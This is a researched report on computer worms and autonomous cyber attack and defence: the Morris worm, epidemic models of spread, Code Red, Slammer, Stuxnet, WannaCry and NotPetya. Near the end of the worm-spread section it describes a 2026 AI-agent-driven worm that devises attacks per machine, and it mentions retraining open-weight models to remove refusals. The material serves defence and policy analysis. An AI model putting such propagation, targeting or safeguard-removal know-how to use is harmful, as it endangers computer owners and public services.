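# Self-propagating malware and the control of autonomous cyber attack and defence

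## What worms, exploits and autonomous cyber systems are

Self-propagating malware, usually called a worm, is harmful software that copies itself from one computer to another without a person having to act. Most worms follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, but in experiments since 2026, AI models have directed worms instead. Worms are one kind of autonomous cyber system, which is software that selects and carries out actions on computers and networks, in attack or defence, without a human approving each one.

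### Vulnerabilities, exploits, payloads and patches

If every door in a block of flats has the same model of lock, and the latch sits too far from the frame, a burglar can open any of them by sliding a plastic card into the gap. The badly placed latch is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Using the card this way is an exploit. What the burglar does once inside, such as taking jewellery or hiding a microphone, corresponds to the payload. A metal plate over the gap is a patch, and it protects only the flats where somebody has fitted one. In software, the vulnerability may be a programming error or a careless setting, the exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses it, and the patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw.

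Releasing a patch also reveals the vulnerability to intruders. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, described a race between intruders trying to use a hole and system managers trying to close it. In October 1988 a group at Berkeley sent out a patch for a file-transfer program. Over the next two months intruders used the same vulnerability to enter computers at the Mitre Corporation and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mitre's staff had patched many of their machines but not the one the intruders found. Livermore's staff had patched the machines that ran Berkeley's software and were still waiting for another vendor's patch for the rest.

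Vendors and users gave GAO several reasons for such delays. One company had to prepare about 12 versions of every patch to cover its different machines. Many system managers did the job part-time, alongside their own research, and some feared that an update would introduce new errors. Patching remains the main preventive measure against worms because they often exploit vulnerabilities that already have a patch, according to *Computer worms*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE.

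### Viruses, worms and botnets

The standard distinction between a worm and a virus is whether the program can run on its own. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, defined a worm as a program that runs independently and can pass a complete working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. It therefore usually spreads only as fast as people share and open infected files, whereas a worm does not have to wait for them to do so.

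Some writers have distinguished worms from viruses differently. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, called the most famous early worm a virus because it took over running processes much as a biological virus takes over a cell. GAO also called it a virus, because that was the popular term. Most engineers now follow Spafford's usage.

Early worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, were benign. The name comes from the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox borrowed it for programs that moved around a network doing useful work and, as Spafford noted, did not break into anything.

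A botnet is a collection of computers that an attacker has taken over and controls remotely, for example to flood a website with traffic. The term applies however the computers were infected, whether by a worm or through deceptive emails. Defenders can try to disable a botnet by cutting the channel it needs to communicate with its operator, but a worm can keep spreading without such a channel.

### The Morris worm

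On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and government laboratories. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in his criminal case, he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. He launched the worm from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to disguise its origin. It had four ways of getting in: errors in two common network programs, a feature that let users move between trusting machines without a password, and password guessing. Some sites reported that guessing quickly broke more than half of their passwords.

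In Spafford's chronology, the worm was running at Cornell at about 5 p.m. and at Stanford by 9 p.m. Before midnight it had reached Berkeley, Princeton, the University of Maryland and an Army research laboratory. It could infect only two families of computer, so some sites were completely protected, by luck or good upkeep. At the University of Pennsylvania it made 210 attempts in twelve hours and found no susceptible machine.

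The worm did harm by copying itself repeatedly onto each machine until the machine slowed severely or crashed. It carried no destructive payload, and GAO found that it did not delete or alter files, intercept private mail or disclose passwords. Estimates before the court put the cost of dealing with it at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while changing them.

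No organisation was responsible for counting infections, and the often-quoted figure of 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, is poorly supported. On the evening of 3 November, two MIT officials told a television crew that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000 machines. Eichin and Rochlis, who were on the MIT team, later called that rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 machines on the internet, although other sites had different mixes of equipment. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected, or roughly 2 to 5 per cent.

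Even the lower figure was more than Morris had expected, because of a safeguard he wrote himself. He wanted the worm to be inconspicuous, so he had each new copy check whether another was already running on the machine and, if so, stop. A system manager could have kept the worm out by setting a computer to answer "yes" falsely, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often copies would try the same machine. At that ratio, seventy attempts on an infected computer would leave about ten surplus copies, and one computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts between midnight and 7.30 a.m. Morris had also counted on routine shutdowns to clear out the copies, but those happened only every week or two.

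Spafford thought the one-in-seven exception was probably the main cause of the overload, though he read the code slightly differently, as making a seventh of all copies never check for others. Eichin and Rochlis gave more weight to faults in the check. If several copies arrived within a few seconds of one another, most of them could survive it. On a slow machine, the exchange between two copies could time out, leaving both running. Even a copy set to quit worked through a long list of tasks before stopping. Extra copies slowed the machine, which made the check fail more often. Each copy also tried its targets in a different order, so a crowded machine infected others faster. Judging by mail logs, Morris had apparently been testing one of the break-in methods at Cornell since 19 October. A limit on copying is much harder to test on a few machines than a break-in method is, because it depends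 on how many other copies are running.

Morris soon saw that the worm, which he had designed to be hard to kill, was out of control. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and at 3.34 a.m. an anonymous message went out with instructions for stopping it. The message took more than a day to arrive because the worm had clogged some of the machines along the route and managers had shut down others. Many sites had disconnected from the network, which blocked both the worm and information on how to remove it. Researchers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures within twelve hours of the worm's discovery, and by Friday evening, two days after the release, most sites were clean.

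A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that he had not meant to cause any loss. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

The outbreak also led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. People who found the worm on their machines had not known whom to tell. Two scientists at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, had led much of the response, and within days they proposed a permanent team, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. The team started work at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November 1988. DARPA (1988) announced it that December as a prototype for similar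 teams elsewhere. It had a core of five people and more than a hundred specialists on call, and it could recommend actions but not order them. By January 2026 the international association of such teams had more than 820 members in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

### Degrees of autonomy

Morris's worm spread in November 1988 without anyone, including Morris, approving individual infections. In that sense it was autonomous, although it did no reasoning and only worked through the methods he had given it. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, calls a system autonomous if it can pursue its goal in some environment while no person directs it in real time. People control such a system beforehand, when they write and launch it.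 This definition covers the worm and does not require AI. Many firewalls also meet it, since they admit or block network traffic by preset criteria without real-time direction from their users.

Some computer scientists define autonomy more narrowly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives. By that definition the Morris worm, with its built-in methods and its list of 432 likely passwords, is barely autonomous. The choice of definition matters in practice because a rule that covered only software able to learn would exclude the Morris worm and every other worm that runs on fixed instructions. The Australian paper prefers the broad definition on the ground that the law is mainly concerned with effects.

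Autonomy is a matter of degree. The least autonomous software applies fixed rules, as the firewall and the Morris worm do. More autonomous software chooses among options as conditions change. Mayhem, the program that won a DARPA contest in 2016, decided without human help which of its own vulnerabilities to patch, which opponents to attack and which exploits to use on them. An AI agent is more autonomous still. It is a program built around an AI model that receives a goal, plans the steps, carries them out with software tools and revises the plan when a step fails. It may come up with a step that no programmer specified. The boundaries between these levels are blurry, and one system can be highly autonomous in one function and not at all in another. The Australian paper therefore treats labels such as "semi-autonomous" with caution and considers whether a system performs a significant function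 with a significant degree of autonomy.

Two phrases from the debate about military weapons describe the role people play in such a system. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, security software that detects a suspicious login could wait for an analyst's approval before locking the account (in the loop), or lock it at once and let the analyst reverse the decision (on the loop). A person on the loop has little control unless they can see what is happening, have time to decide and have a working means of stopping the system. Morris could see his worm multiplying but had no effective way to halt it.

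### Open-weight models

Who can stop an AI agent depends partly on how users get access to its underlying model. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some companies keep that file on their own servers and answer requests over the internet, so they can refuse a request, close an account or retire the model. Others publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware without connecting to the maker's servers.

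The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. It can take down the download page or attach stricter terms to the next version, but anyone who has a copy can keep it and retrain it to remove built-in refusals. A safer version also differs from a software patch, because the owner of a vulnerable computer has a reason to install a patch, while an attacker who is content with the old model has reason to keep it.

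### Three questions about control

Code that spreads or acts by itself raises three questions for governments. The first is how controlling it differs from controlling physical weapons, given that a copy costs almost nothing to make and an author can lose control of a program within hours. The second is how to regulate autonomous cyber systems when the same broad definition covers both a firewall and a worm. The third is whether building autonomous defence encourages autonomous attack, since the same ability can serve both. Mayhem could find software vulnerabilities without human help, and in the contest it used that ability both to patch its own programs and to attack its rivals'.

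## How fast a worm spreads and what stops it

A worm spreads through computers much as an infection spreads through people, and the same equation describes both fairly well. Defenders can use it to estimate how long they have to react and which measures could end an outbreak.

### The epidemic model

Suppose that a fixed number of machines have the vulnerability a worm exploits, and call the infected share of them i. At the start, each infected machine infects b others per hour. Later, some of its attempts reach machines that already have the worm, and only the uninfected share, 1 − i, can still catch it. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

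di/dt = b·i·(1 − i)

While i is small, the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/b hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Growth is fastest when half the machines have the worm. After that, fewer uninfected machines remain, so growth slows and the curve flattens into an S shape.

For a worm that picks internet addresses at random, b is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per hour, multiplied by the chance that an address belongs to a vulnerable machine. Moore, Shannon and colleagues assumed in *Internet Quarantine* that 360,000 of about 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so roughly one attempt in 12,000 finds a target. A machine making ten attempts a second would find one about every 20 minutes, so b is about 3 per hour. The worm spreads faster if it tries addresses faster or if more machines share the vulnerability.

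Now suppose that people clean and patch infected machines, or disconnect them, at a rate g. The equation becomes

di/dt = b·i·s − g·i

where s is the share of machines that are still vulnerable and uninfected. At the start s is almost 1, so the infected share grows only if b is larger than g, or b/g exceeds 1. An infected machine stays active for 1/g hours on average, and b/g is the number of others it infects in that time. If that number is below one, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

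Machines that are immune before the worm arrives lower the starting value of s. If their share is p, the number of infected machines cannot grow when b·(1 − p) < g, or p > 1 − g/b. If each copy of the worm would infect four machines on average with none immune, b/g is 4 and more than three-quarters of the machines must be immune. If each copy would infect 1.25, the threshold is a fifth. Unpatched machines benefit too, as unvaccinated people do in a well-vaccinated town.

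### Code Red

Code Red exploited a vulnerability in Microsoft's web server software. A security firm announced the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because a programming error made every infected machine try the same addresses. On 19 July a version without that error began to spread. Moore, Shannon and Brown detected it by watching a block of otherwise quiet addresses, about one in every 256 on the internet. In *Code-Red*, they report 359,104 infected machines in less than 14 hours, with a peak of 2,000 new infections a minute.

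The simple equation fits the first hours well. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) estimated b at 1.8 per hour from one site's records, and the *Code-Red* paper estimated it at 1.6 from its own. After those first hours, the real curve fell below the model's. Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, Coordinated Universal Time, which nobody could have predicted without reading the code. Before midnight, people were already patching, restarting and disconnecting machines. The volume of infection attempts also crashed or slowed some routers, the devices that pass traffic between networks, which hindered the worm itself.

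Staniford and his co-authors concluded that Code Red had found nearly all its potential victims several hours before midnight. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) disagreed in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*. In their model, b falls as congestion grows, and people remove both infected and uninfected machines. The model gives an infected share of about 60 per cent at 19:00 and reproduces a decline in the worm's activity over the last five hours, which the simple equation cannot do. They chose their parameters to match the data, so the 60 per cent is less certain than the decline. They also warned that predictions from the simple model will overestimate a worm's spread.

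### Slammer

Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, attacked Microsoft's database software and infected at least 75,000 machines. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The worm carried no harmful payload, but its traffic cut off many sites, disabled cash machines and led to cancelled flights.

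Slammer spread so fast because it did not wait for replies. A machine infected with Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer or a time-out. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which an infected machine could send as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early on, each infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second on average, and the highest observed rate was 26,000. Moore and colleagues had measured about 11 a second for Code Red.

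Slammer's spread fitted the equation extremely well for about three minutes, until it was making more than 55 million attempts a second across the internet. The rate of attempts then levelled off abruptly, because the worm was spreading so fast that its copies were competing for bandwidth and some networks shut down under the load.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) gives Slammer a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in the first minute, against 37 minutes for Code Red. Both figures look slightly too long. The report equates 8.5 seconds with a rate of 7 infections a minute, but 60 seconds divided by 7 is the average time one machine takes to infect another. In the model, the infected population doubles in 0.69 of that time, or about 6 seconds. Code Red's 37 minutes likewise matches a rate of 1.6 infections an hour, for which the model gives a doubling time of 26 minutes. Slammer spread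 more than 200 times as fast by either calculation.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had predicted such speeds the year before. In their simulation, a worm that started with a list of likely targets and whose copies avoided repeating one another's work infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in roughly 15 minutes. They also calculated that a worm whose author had listed almost every target in advance could infect some three million servers in under 30 seconds. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), Staniford and a slightly different team wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time. Their new simulation, of a Slammer-like worm with a complete list, reached 95 per cent of one million machines in 510 milliseconds. These figures come from calculation and simulation, but Slammer had by then shown that a real worm could spread faster than any human could respond.

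### A fast and a slow outbreak compared

In the model, a worm that starts on one of 75,000 vulnerable machines, about as many as Slammer infected, reaches half of them after 16.2 doubling times. That is one more than uninterrupted doubling would need, because targets become scarcer as the worm spreads. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds this takes 2.3 minutes, or 1.6 minutes if the true figure is 6 seconds. With a doubling time of two days it takes about 32 days. One estimate for AI programs that copy themselves across household devices also puts the doubling time in days.

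If someone notices the outbreak when a thousand machines have the worm, half of all the machines will be infected less than a minute later in the fast case and 12 days later in the slow case.

A worm stops spreading if people clean and patch infected machines within an average time of 1/b after infection, which is the doubling time divided by 0.69. If infections double every two days, the limit is about 2.9 days, which is demanding but which people could meet with organised effort. If they double every 8.5 seconds, the limit is about 12 seconds.

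When a worm spreads fast, governments and companies can therefore rely only on measures already in place: installed patches, divided networks and automatic defences. The power to order a network to block traffic is of little use if the outbreak is over before anyone reads the order. A slow worm leaves time to warn owners, write a patch, disconnect infected customers or obtain a court order, and the result depends on whether an institution is ready to take these steps.

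In 2002, Staniford and colleagues proposed a centre for responding to worms, modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They wrote that defenders at the time identified outbreaks through informal email lists, which took hours at best. The centre would run sensors across the internet, keep experts on call to analyse worms, and distribute instructions for blocking them. The proposal left open who would control the blocking equipment and who would pay if it damaged legitimate traffic.

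They also explained why slow worms may leave less time to respond than the arithmetic suggests, since a response can start only when somebody notices the worm. A worm could spread only when its host was already contacting another machine, so that its traffic looked normal. In November 2001, computers at one university exchanged data with about 9 million addresses over a single file-sharing network. A worm that exploited that network's software could have reached a similar number of machines within a month, with few outward signs.

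### What each countermeasure changes

**Patching** lowers b because it shrinks the vulnerable population, so random attempts find fewer targets. Machines with wrong clocks kept Code Red alive until it resumed on 1 August 2001. Staniford's team then measured b at 0.7 per hour, down from 1.8, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the machines in between. The *Code-Red* researchers measured patching directly by testing 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day. They found that it advanced by only about 1.5 per cent a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage. Only 32 per cent had the patch when the worm returned, and the share then rose to 64 per cent. Some of the difference between the inferred and surveyed shares may come from machines that people had shielded or switched off without patching.

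The number of infected machines rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server and were therefore at risk. By 14 August owners had patched 66 per cent of the infected machines in the United Kingdom but only 13 per cent in China. Slammer's victims had even less excuse, since the vulnerability had been public for six months and Microsoft had released the patch before that.

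**Network segmentation** means dividing a network into parts and restricting traffic between them. It lowers b, because an infected machine can reach fewer others, and it can confine an outbreak to the vulnerable machines in one part. The barriers have to cover every route the worm can take. Nimda, a worm released in September 2001, had at least five ways of spreading, including email and infected web pages. Many firewalls let email through and left mail servers to remove malware, but those servers could detect only malware that somebody had already analysed. Once a worm is past the outer firewall, little stops it from spreading through an undivided internal network.

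**Filtering** blocks the worm's traffic between machines. *Internet Quarantine* compared two forms of it in simulations of a worm like Code Red, assuming at first that every network took part. Blocking all traffic from known infected machines kept the worm to 1 per cent of its targets only if each block took effect within 20 minutes of infection. An infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find its next victim, so this form of filtering amounts to raising g until b/g drops below one. Recognising the worm's code and blocking it everywhere cuts b to zero for all copies at once, and defenders could achieve the same result if they started within two hours. For a worm making 1,000 attempts a second, they had to start within two minutes.

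Filtering is much less effective when it covers only part of the internet. When the 100 best-connected internet providers had filters, a worm making 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18 per cent of its targets within a day through the few unfiltered paths, however fast the filters reacted. Filters at the edges of customers' networks were less effective than filters at large providers, because a large provider also carries traffic between other networks.

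Slammer was unusually easy to filter because it used a network port that few essential services needed. Many sites blocked that port within an hour, which relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections. Had the worm used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. A milder measure is to limit how many new machines each computer may contact per second. Moore and colleagues estimated that if every computer had such a limit, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, though still exponentially.

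**Clean-up** raises g. It works best with patching, because a cleaned machine that is still vulnerable can be infected again. Restarting a computer removed Code Red from its memory, but on 19 July the worm was so common that it infected many machines while their owners were applying the patch. If cleaned machines go straight back into the vulnerable population and b/g is above one, the outbreak never ends in the model, and the infected share settles at 1 − g/b. Some defenders have proposed speeding up clean-up with a counter-worm, a worm released to remove another worm or patch the machines it reaches.

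### Where the model fails

Chance matters early in an outbreak, when a few lucky hits can put a worm well ahead of the average. In 100 simulated outbreaks of a Code Red-like worm, *Internet Quarantine* found that the average infected share after four hours was 55 per cent, but in the worst 5 per cent of outbreaks it had passed about 80 per cent. Its defences were therefore designed for the bad cases. Zou and colleagues found almost no variation between runs, but in their simulation each infected machine made its early attempts at nearly fixed intervals, which removes much of the random variation.

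The equation also assumes that every infected machine is equally likely to reach every other machine. Code Red II, an unrelated worm of August 2001 that used the same vulnerability as Code Red, did not fit that assumption because it tried nearby addresses seven times out of eight. Machines on one network often run the same software, so the worm could spread quickly through some networks while infecting few machines on others, a pattern that an average value of b describes poorly.

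A worm that can change its method of attack is a more serious problem. In the model, a fixed population of machines has a particular vulnerability, and patching a machine removes it from that population for good. Against a worm with several exploits, a machine is immune only if it resists all of them, so it is much harder to make the required share of machines, 1 − g/b, immune. Staniford and his co-authors foresaw worms that could receive new exploits after release. With a new exploit, a few thousand surviving copies could start a second outbreak among machines that had been safe from the first.

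An AI-driven worm uses an AI model at run time to devise its attacks, so nobody has to send it new exploits. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that works out a separate attack strategy for each machine it encounters. It spread across a test network of Windows, Linux and internet-connected devices by exploiting common weaknesses in corporate networks. Any machine with a weakness the AI model can find and use is vulnerable to such a worm, so defenders cannot count the vulnerable machines in advance by checking who has installed a particular patch.

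## What limited Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya

People who release a worm can try to limit its spread, so that it reaches only certain machines, or its effect, so that the payload does nothing on most of the machines it reaches. Investigators attribute three of the best-documented worms to governments: Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, WannaCry to North Korea, and NotPetya to Russia. Stuxnet had both kinds of limit, while NotPetya had limits only on its spread. WannaCry's only limit was a kill switch, a mechanism that stops released software when a signal, date or condition occurs.

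### Stuxnet's limits on effect

*Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2022) attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where industrial computers called controllers managed the valves and motors of thousands of centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed. It spread between ordinary Windows computers until it found one that engineers used to program the controllers, then altered the controllers' code.

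According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis of the code by the security company Symantec, Stuxnet's payload acted only on one type of controller, and only if that controller was connected to at least 33 motor drives from two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. Before attacking, it monitored the drives for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at the expected speeds. It then sped the motors up for 15 minutes, let them run normally for about four weeks, and slowed them almost to a stop in a 50-minute attack.

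Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, argues that the attackers also deliberately limited the damage at Natanz. The plant had a protection system that isolated failing centrifuges, and the attackers left it working during the speed attack, although the worm contained code that could have disabled it. Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial controllers, thinks they wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. He estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years. Destroying all of the roughly 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 at once would, by his estimate, have delayed it no longer, because Iran had another 5,000 in stock. The actual damage is uncertain, because nobody has published how many controllers the worm infected.

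Symantec found a gap in Stuxnet's checks. The worm carried an unfinished second attack on a larger model of controller, and it could copy parts of this attack onto such a controller without the same check for a matching set-up. The copied code never ran, but if a controller stored its own data under a label that the worm also used, the worm would have changed three values there and might have disrupted whatever the controller was running.

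### How Stuxnet left its target

The earliest known version of Stuxnet could hardly spread. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues date it to November 2007 or earlier. They report that it spread only through infected project files for the software that programs industrial controllers, so it could not infect a computer without that software.

The version of Stuxnet that appeared in 2009 could infect almost any Windows computer, over a local network or from a USB stick. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their means of getting the worm directly onto the computers of people with access to the plant. But they limited how it spread. Unlike Code Red and Slammer, it never tried random internet addresses. Its files deleted themselves from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers, an infected computer stopped copying the worm to new sticks after 21 days, and no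 copy would install itself after 24 June 2012.

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had nevertheless counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran, and had seen infected addresses in more than 155 countries. Each copy of the worm carried a record of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections across 1,800 network domains back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

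The cap on USB sticks could not have prevented this. It allowed each stick to cause three infections, in addition to any over local networks, and an outbreak keeps growing if each infection leads to more than one other on average. If each leads to three others, ten infections grow to a total of more than 10,000 in six generations. The cap may have slowed the worm, since many of the infections that Symantec traced had led to only one other, but Symantec thought a shortage of samples was a more likely explanation for that pattern.

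Langner argues that Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz while working as designed, and rejects the popular account that a programming error let it escape onto the internet. Contractors at the plant would have taken infected laptops to other clients, such as a cement works, whose other contractors then carried the worm further. Some of these companies connected distant offices or staff through private links, which the worm treated as part of the local network, so it could spread between continents.

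Stuxnet's attackers probably expected some infections outside the target, because the worm reported the address of each infected computer to servers they controlled. Symantec called these infections "collateral damage" and suggested that the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach the target.

The attackers also had no way to call off the attack. Langner found nothing in the worm that could remove the malicious code from a controller. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the connection to the attackers' servers, after which the copies in Iran ran without outside control. A small Belarusian antivirus company had reported the worm that June, two years before its end date. Analysts then published how it worked, and Langner warned that other attackers could reuse its methods against ordinary power stations and chemical plants, which resemble one another much more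 than enrichment plants do.

### The leaked exploits

WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on EternalBlue, an exploit from the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI study, traces the exploit's history from public reporting. NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding a vulnerability in Windows file sharing and writing the exploit, which let an intruder take full control of a machine without the user doing anything. The agency used EternalBlue for at least five years without telling Microsoft, and during that time about 400 million computers became exposed to it.

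A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. WannaCry followed on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June. By the dates Halstead and Righetti give, NotPetya came ten and a half weeks after the leak, although they describe both worms as appearing within two months of it. NotPetya's developers may have had the exploit since February.

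Owners therefore had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Many did, but hundreds of thousands of machines remained unprotected. Microsoft said it knew of no WannaCry infection on Windows 10, then its newest system.

### WannaCry

WannaCry encrypted the files on each machine and demanded payment to unlock them. It tried to infect other machines on the local network and at random addresses across the internet, so its design did not limit it to any country or type of victim. It infected about 230,000 machines in seven hours, doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. This was slower than Code Red and far slower than Slammer, and left just enough time for a person to intervene.

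Before encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a gibberish web address, and it did no harm if a live page answered. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address about seven hours into the outbreak. Nobody owned it, so he registered it for a small fee, which stopped nearly all further encryption and sharply slowed the spread. The security firm Kryptos Logic claims that this prevented 14 to 16 million infections, although that figure includes repeated infections of the same machine.

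The kill switch worked only on machines that could reach the address. Some internet providers and companies may have blocked the address, perhaps because they thought it was part of the attack, and the worm went on encrypting files on machines in their networks.

It is unclear why the switch existed. Halstead and Righetti call it accidental in their summary, but elsewhere they allow that the attackers may have wanted some control over the spread. Hutchins thinks that flaws in the code point to an early, unintended release. The switch was useful to defenders because anyone who read the code could operate it.

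England's National Health Service was among WannaCry's most prominent victims. Researchers estimated that the attack cost its hospitals and specialist clinics £5.9 million, excluding family doctors and dentists, while the health department estimated the cost at £92 million. Few victims paid the ransom, so the attackers gained little, and they could not tell which computer a payment was for.

### NotPetya

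The attackers behind NotPetya compromised M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms, and the worm entered each victim's network through that program. The worm then spread inside the network but, unlike WannaCry, did not search the internet for new victims. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the attackers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine.

Very little limited NotPetya's spread inside a network. It used leaked exploits to enter unpatched machines, but it could also take passwords from an infected machine's memory and use them to enter other machines, including patched ones. At one Ukrainian bank it infected 90 per cent of the computers. The payload encrypted files irreversibly, and the ransom demand was probably a disguise.

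NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk ran the accounting program on a single computer in its Ukrainian office, and from there the worm nearly wiped all of the company's data. A vital backup survived on one server in Ghana because a power cut had taken the server offline shortly before. NotPetya also infected every Windows machine in an American hospital network and hit many companies in Russia, the country behind the attack.

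About a quarter of NotPetya infections were outside Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti put the total at roughly 670,000, but that number depends on one anonymous expert's estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine, which he based on what he had seen while helping large companies recover.

Stuxnet had also escaped through its victims' ordinary business connections, but on most of the machines it reached outside Natanz, its payload had nothing to attack. NotPetya's payload destroyed data wherever it ran, so each infection outside Ukraine did as much harm as one inside it, and often cost more because the companies were richer.

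### What the damage estimates rest on

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage (range $1–4 billion) and NotPetya about $10 billion (range $3–10 billion). They think the two worms may have been the most costly cyberattacks ever.

The NotPetya figure has better support. Crosignani and colleagues, whose study Halstead and Righetti rely on, added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They also compared those companies' customers with similar firms and found that the customers lost a further $7.3 billion in revenue. The estimate may overstate the loss to society, since competitors probably picked up some of the sales, or understate it, since it leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company. A different calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5 per cent of the country's output,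 gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's cost and made their own. If each infection had cost as much as one of NotPetya's, the total would be about $4 billion. They treat this as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from the English hospitals gives about $1 billion, but this relies on many subjective assumptions. A footnote in the same report gives another extrapolation from the health service, ranging from $4.4 billion to $68 billion.

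Damage estimates for earlier worms are even less reliable. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig email worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and one widely used dataset gives $65 billion. Many such estimates came from consultancies that did not publish their methods and may have benefited from high numbers.

Halstead and Righetti also ask what the 2017 worms could have done with modest changes, such as WannaCry without its kill switch or NotPetya with the ability to search the internet. Their answer is on the order of $100 billion. They reach it by judgement, from methods that disagree widely:

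- If WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours among unpatched machines, 13 more hours would have brought it to 444 million infections and $3.9 trillion.
- If NotPetya had cost the whole world the same share of output that the minister claimed for Ukraine, the loss would have been $408 billion.
- If it had destroyed 5 per cent of the world's computers, as an official said it did in Ukraine, replacing 100 million machines at $500 each would have cost $50 billion. The report prints $25 billion, apparently an arithmetical slip.
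- The insurance market Lloyd's modelled a ransomware worm that arrives by email and encrypts between 30 and 73 million computers. It estimated losses of $85–193 billion.

The trillion-dollar figure is much too high. Only a little of the excess comes from ignoring that targets run short late in an outbreak, which in the simple epidemic model halves the number of infections after 13 hours. The larger errors come from ignoring that defenders would have patched machines and disconnected networks in that time, and from assuming that damage rises in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work. Halstead and Righetti therefore give weight to the Lloyd's scenarios, though they could not establish how Lloyd's arrived at some of its inputs.

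### Which limits held

Limits on a worm's effects held much better than limits on its spread. A worm can check the machine it is on and do nothing if the machine is not a target, but it can leave a network through laptops, contractors and office connections that its author cannot see. Stuxnet's cap on spread and its end date did not solve this problem, because the cap still allowed exponential growth and the end date came long after the worm had spread around the world.

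Limiting a worm's effect precisely takes a lot of work, however. Langner concludes that Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and must have tested the worm on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas. Such a limit is also useful only to an attacker with a narrow target, not to one who wants ransom payments or general disruption. A proposal to require built-in limits would therefore be hardest to apply to the most indiscriminate worms.

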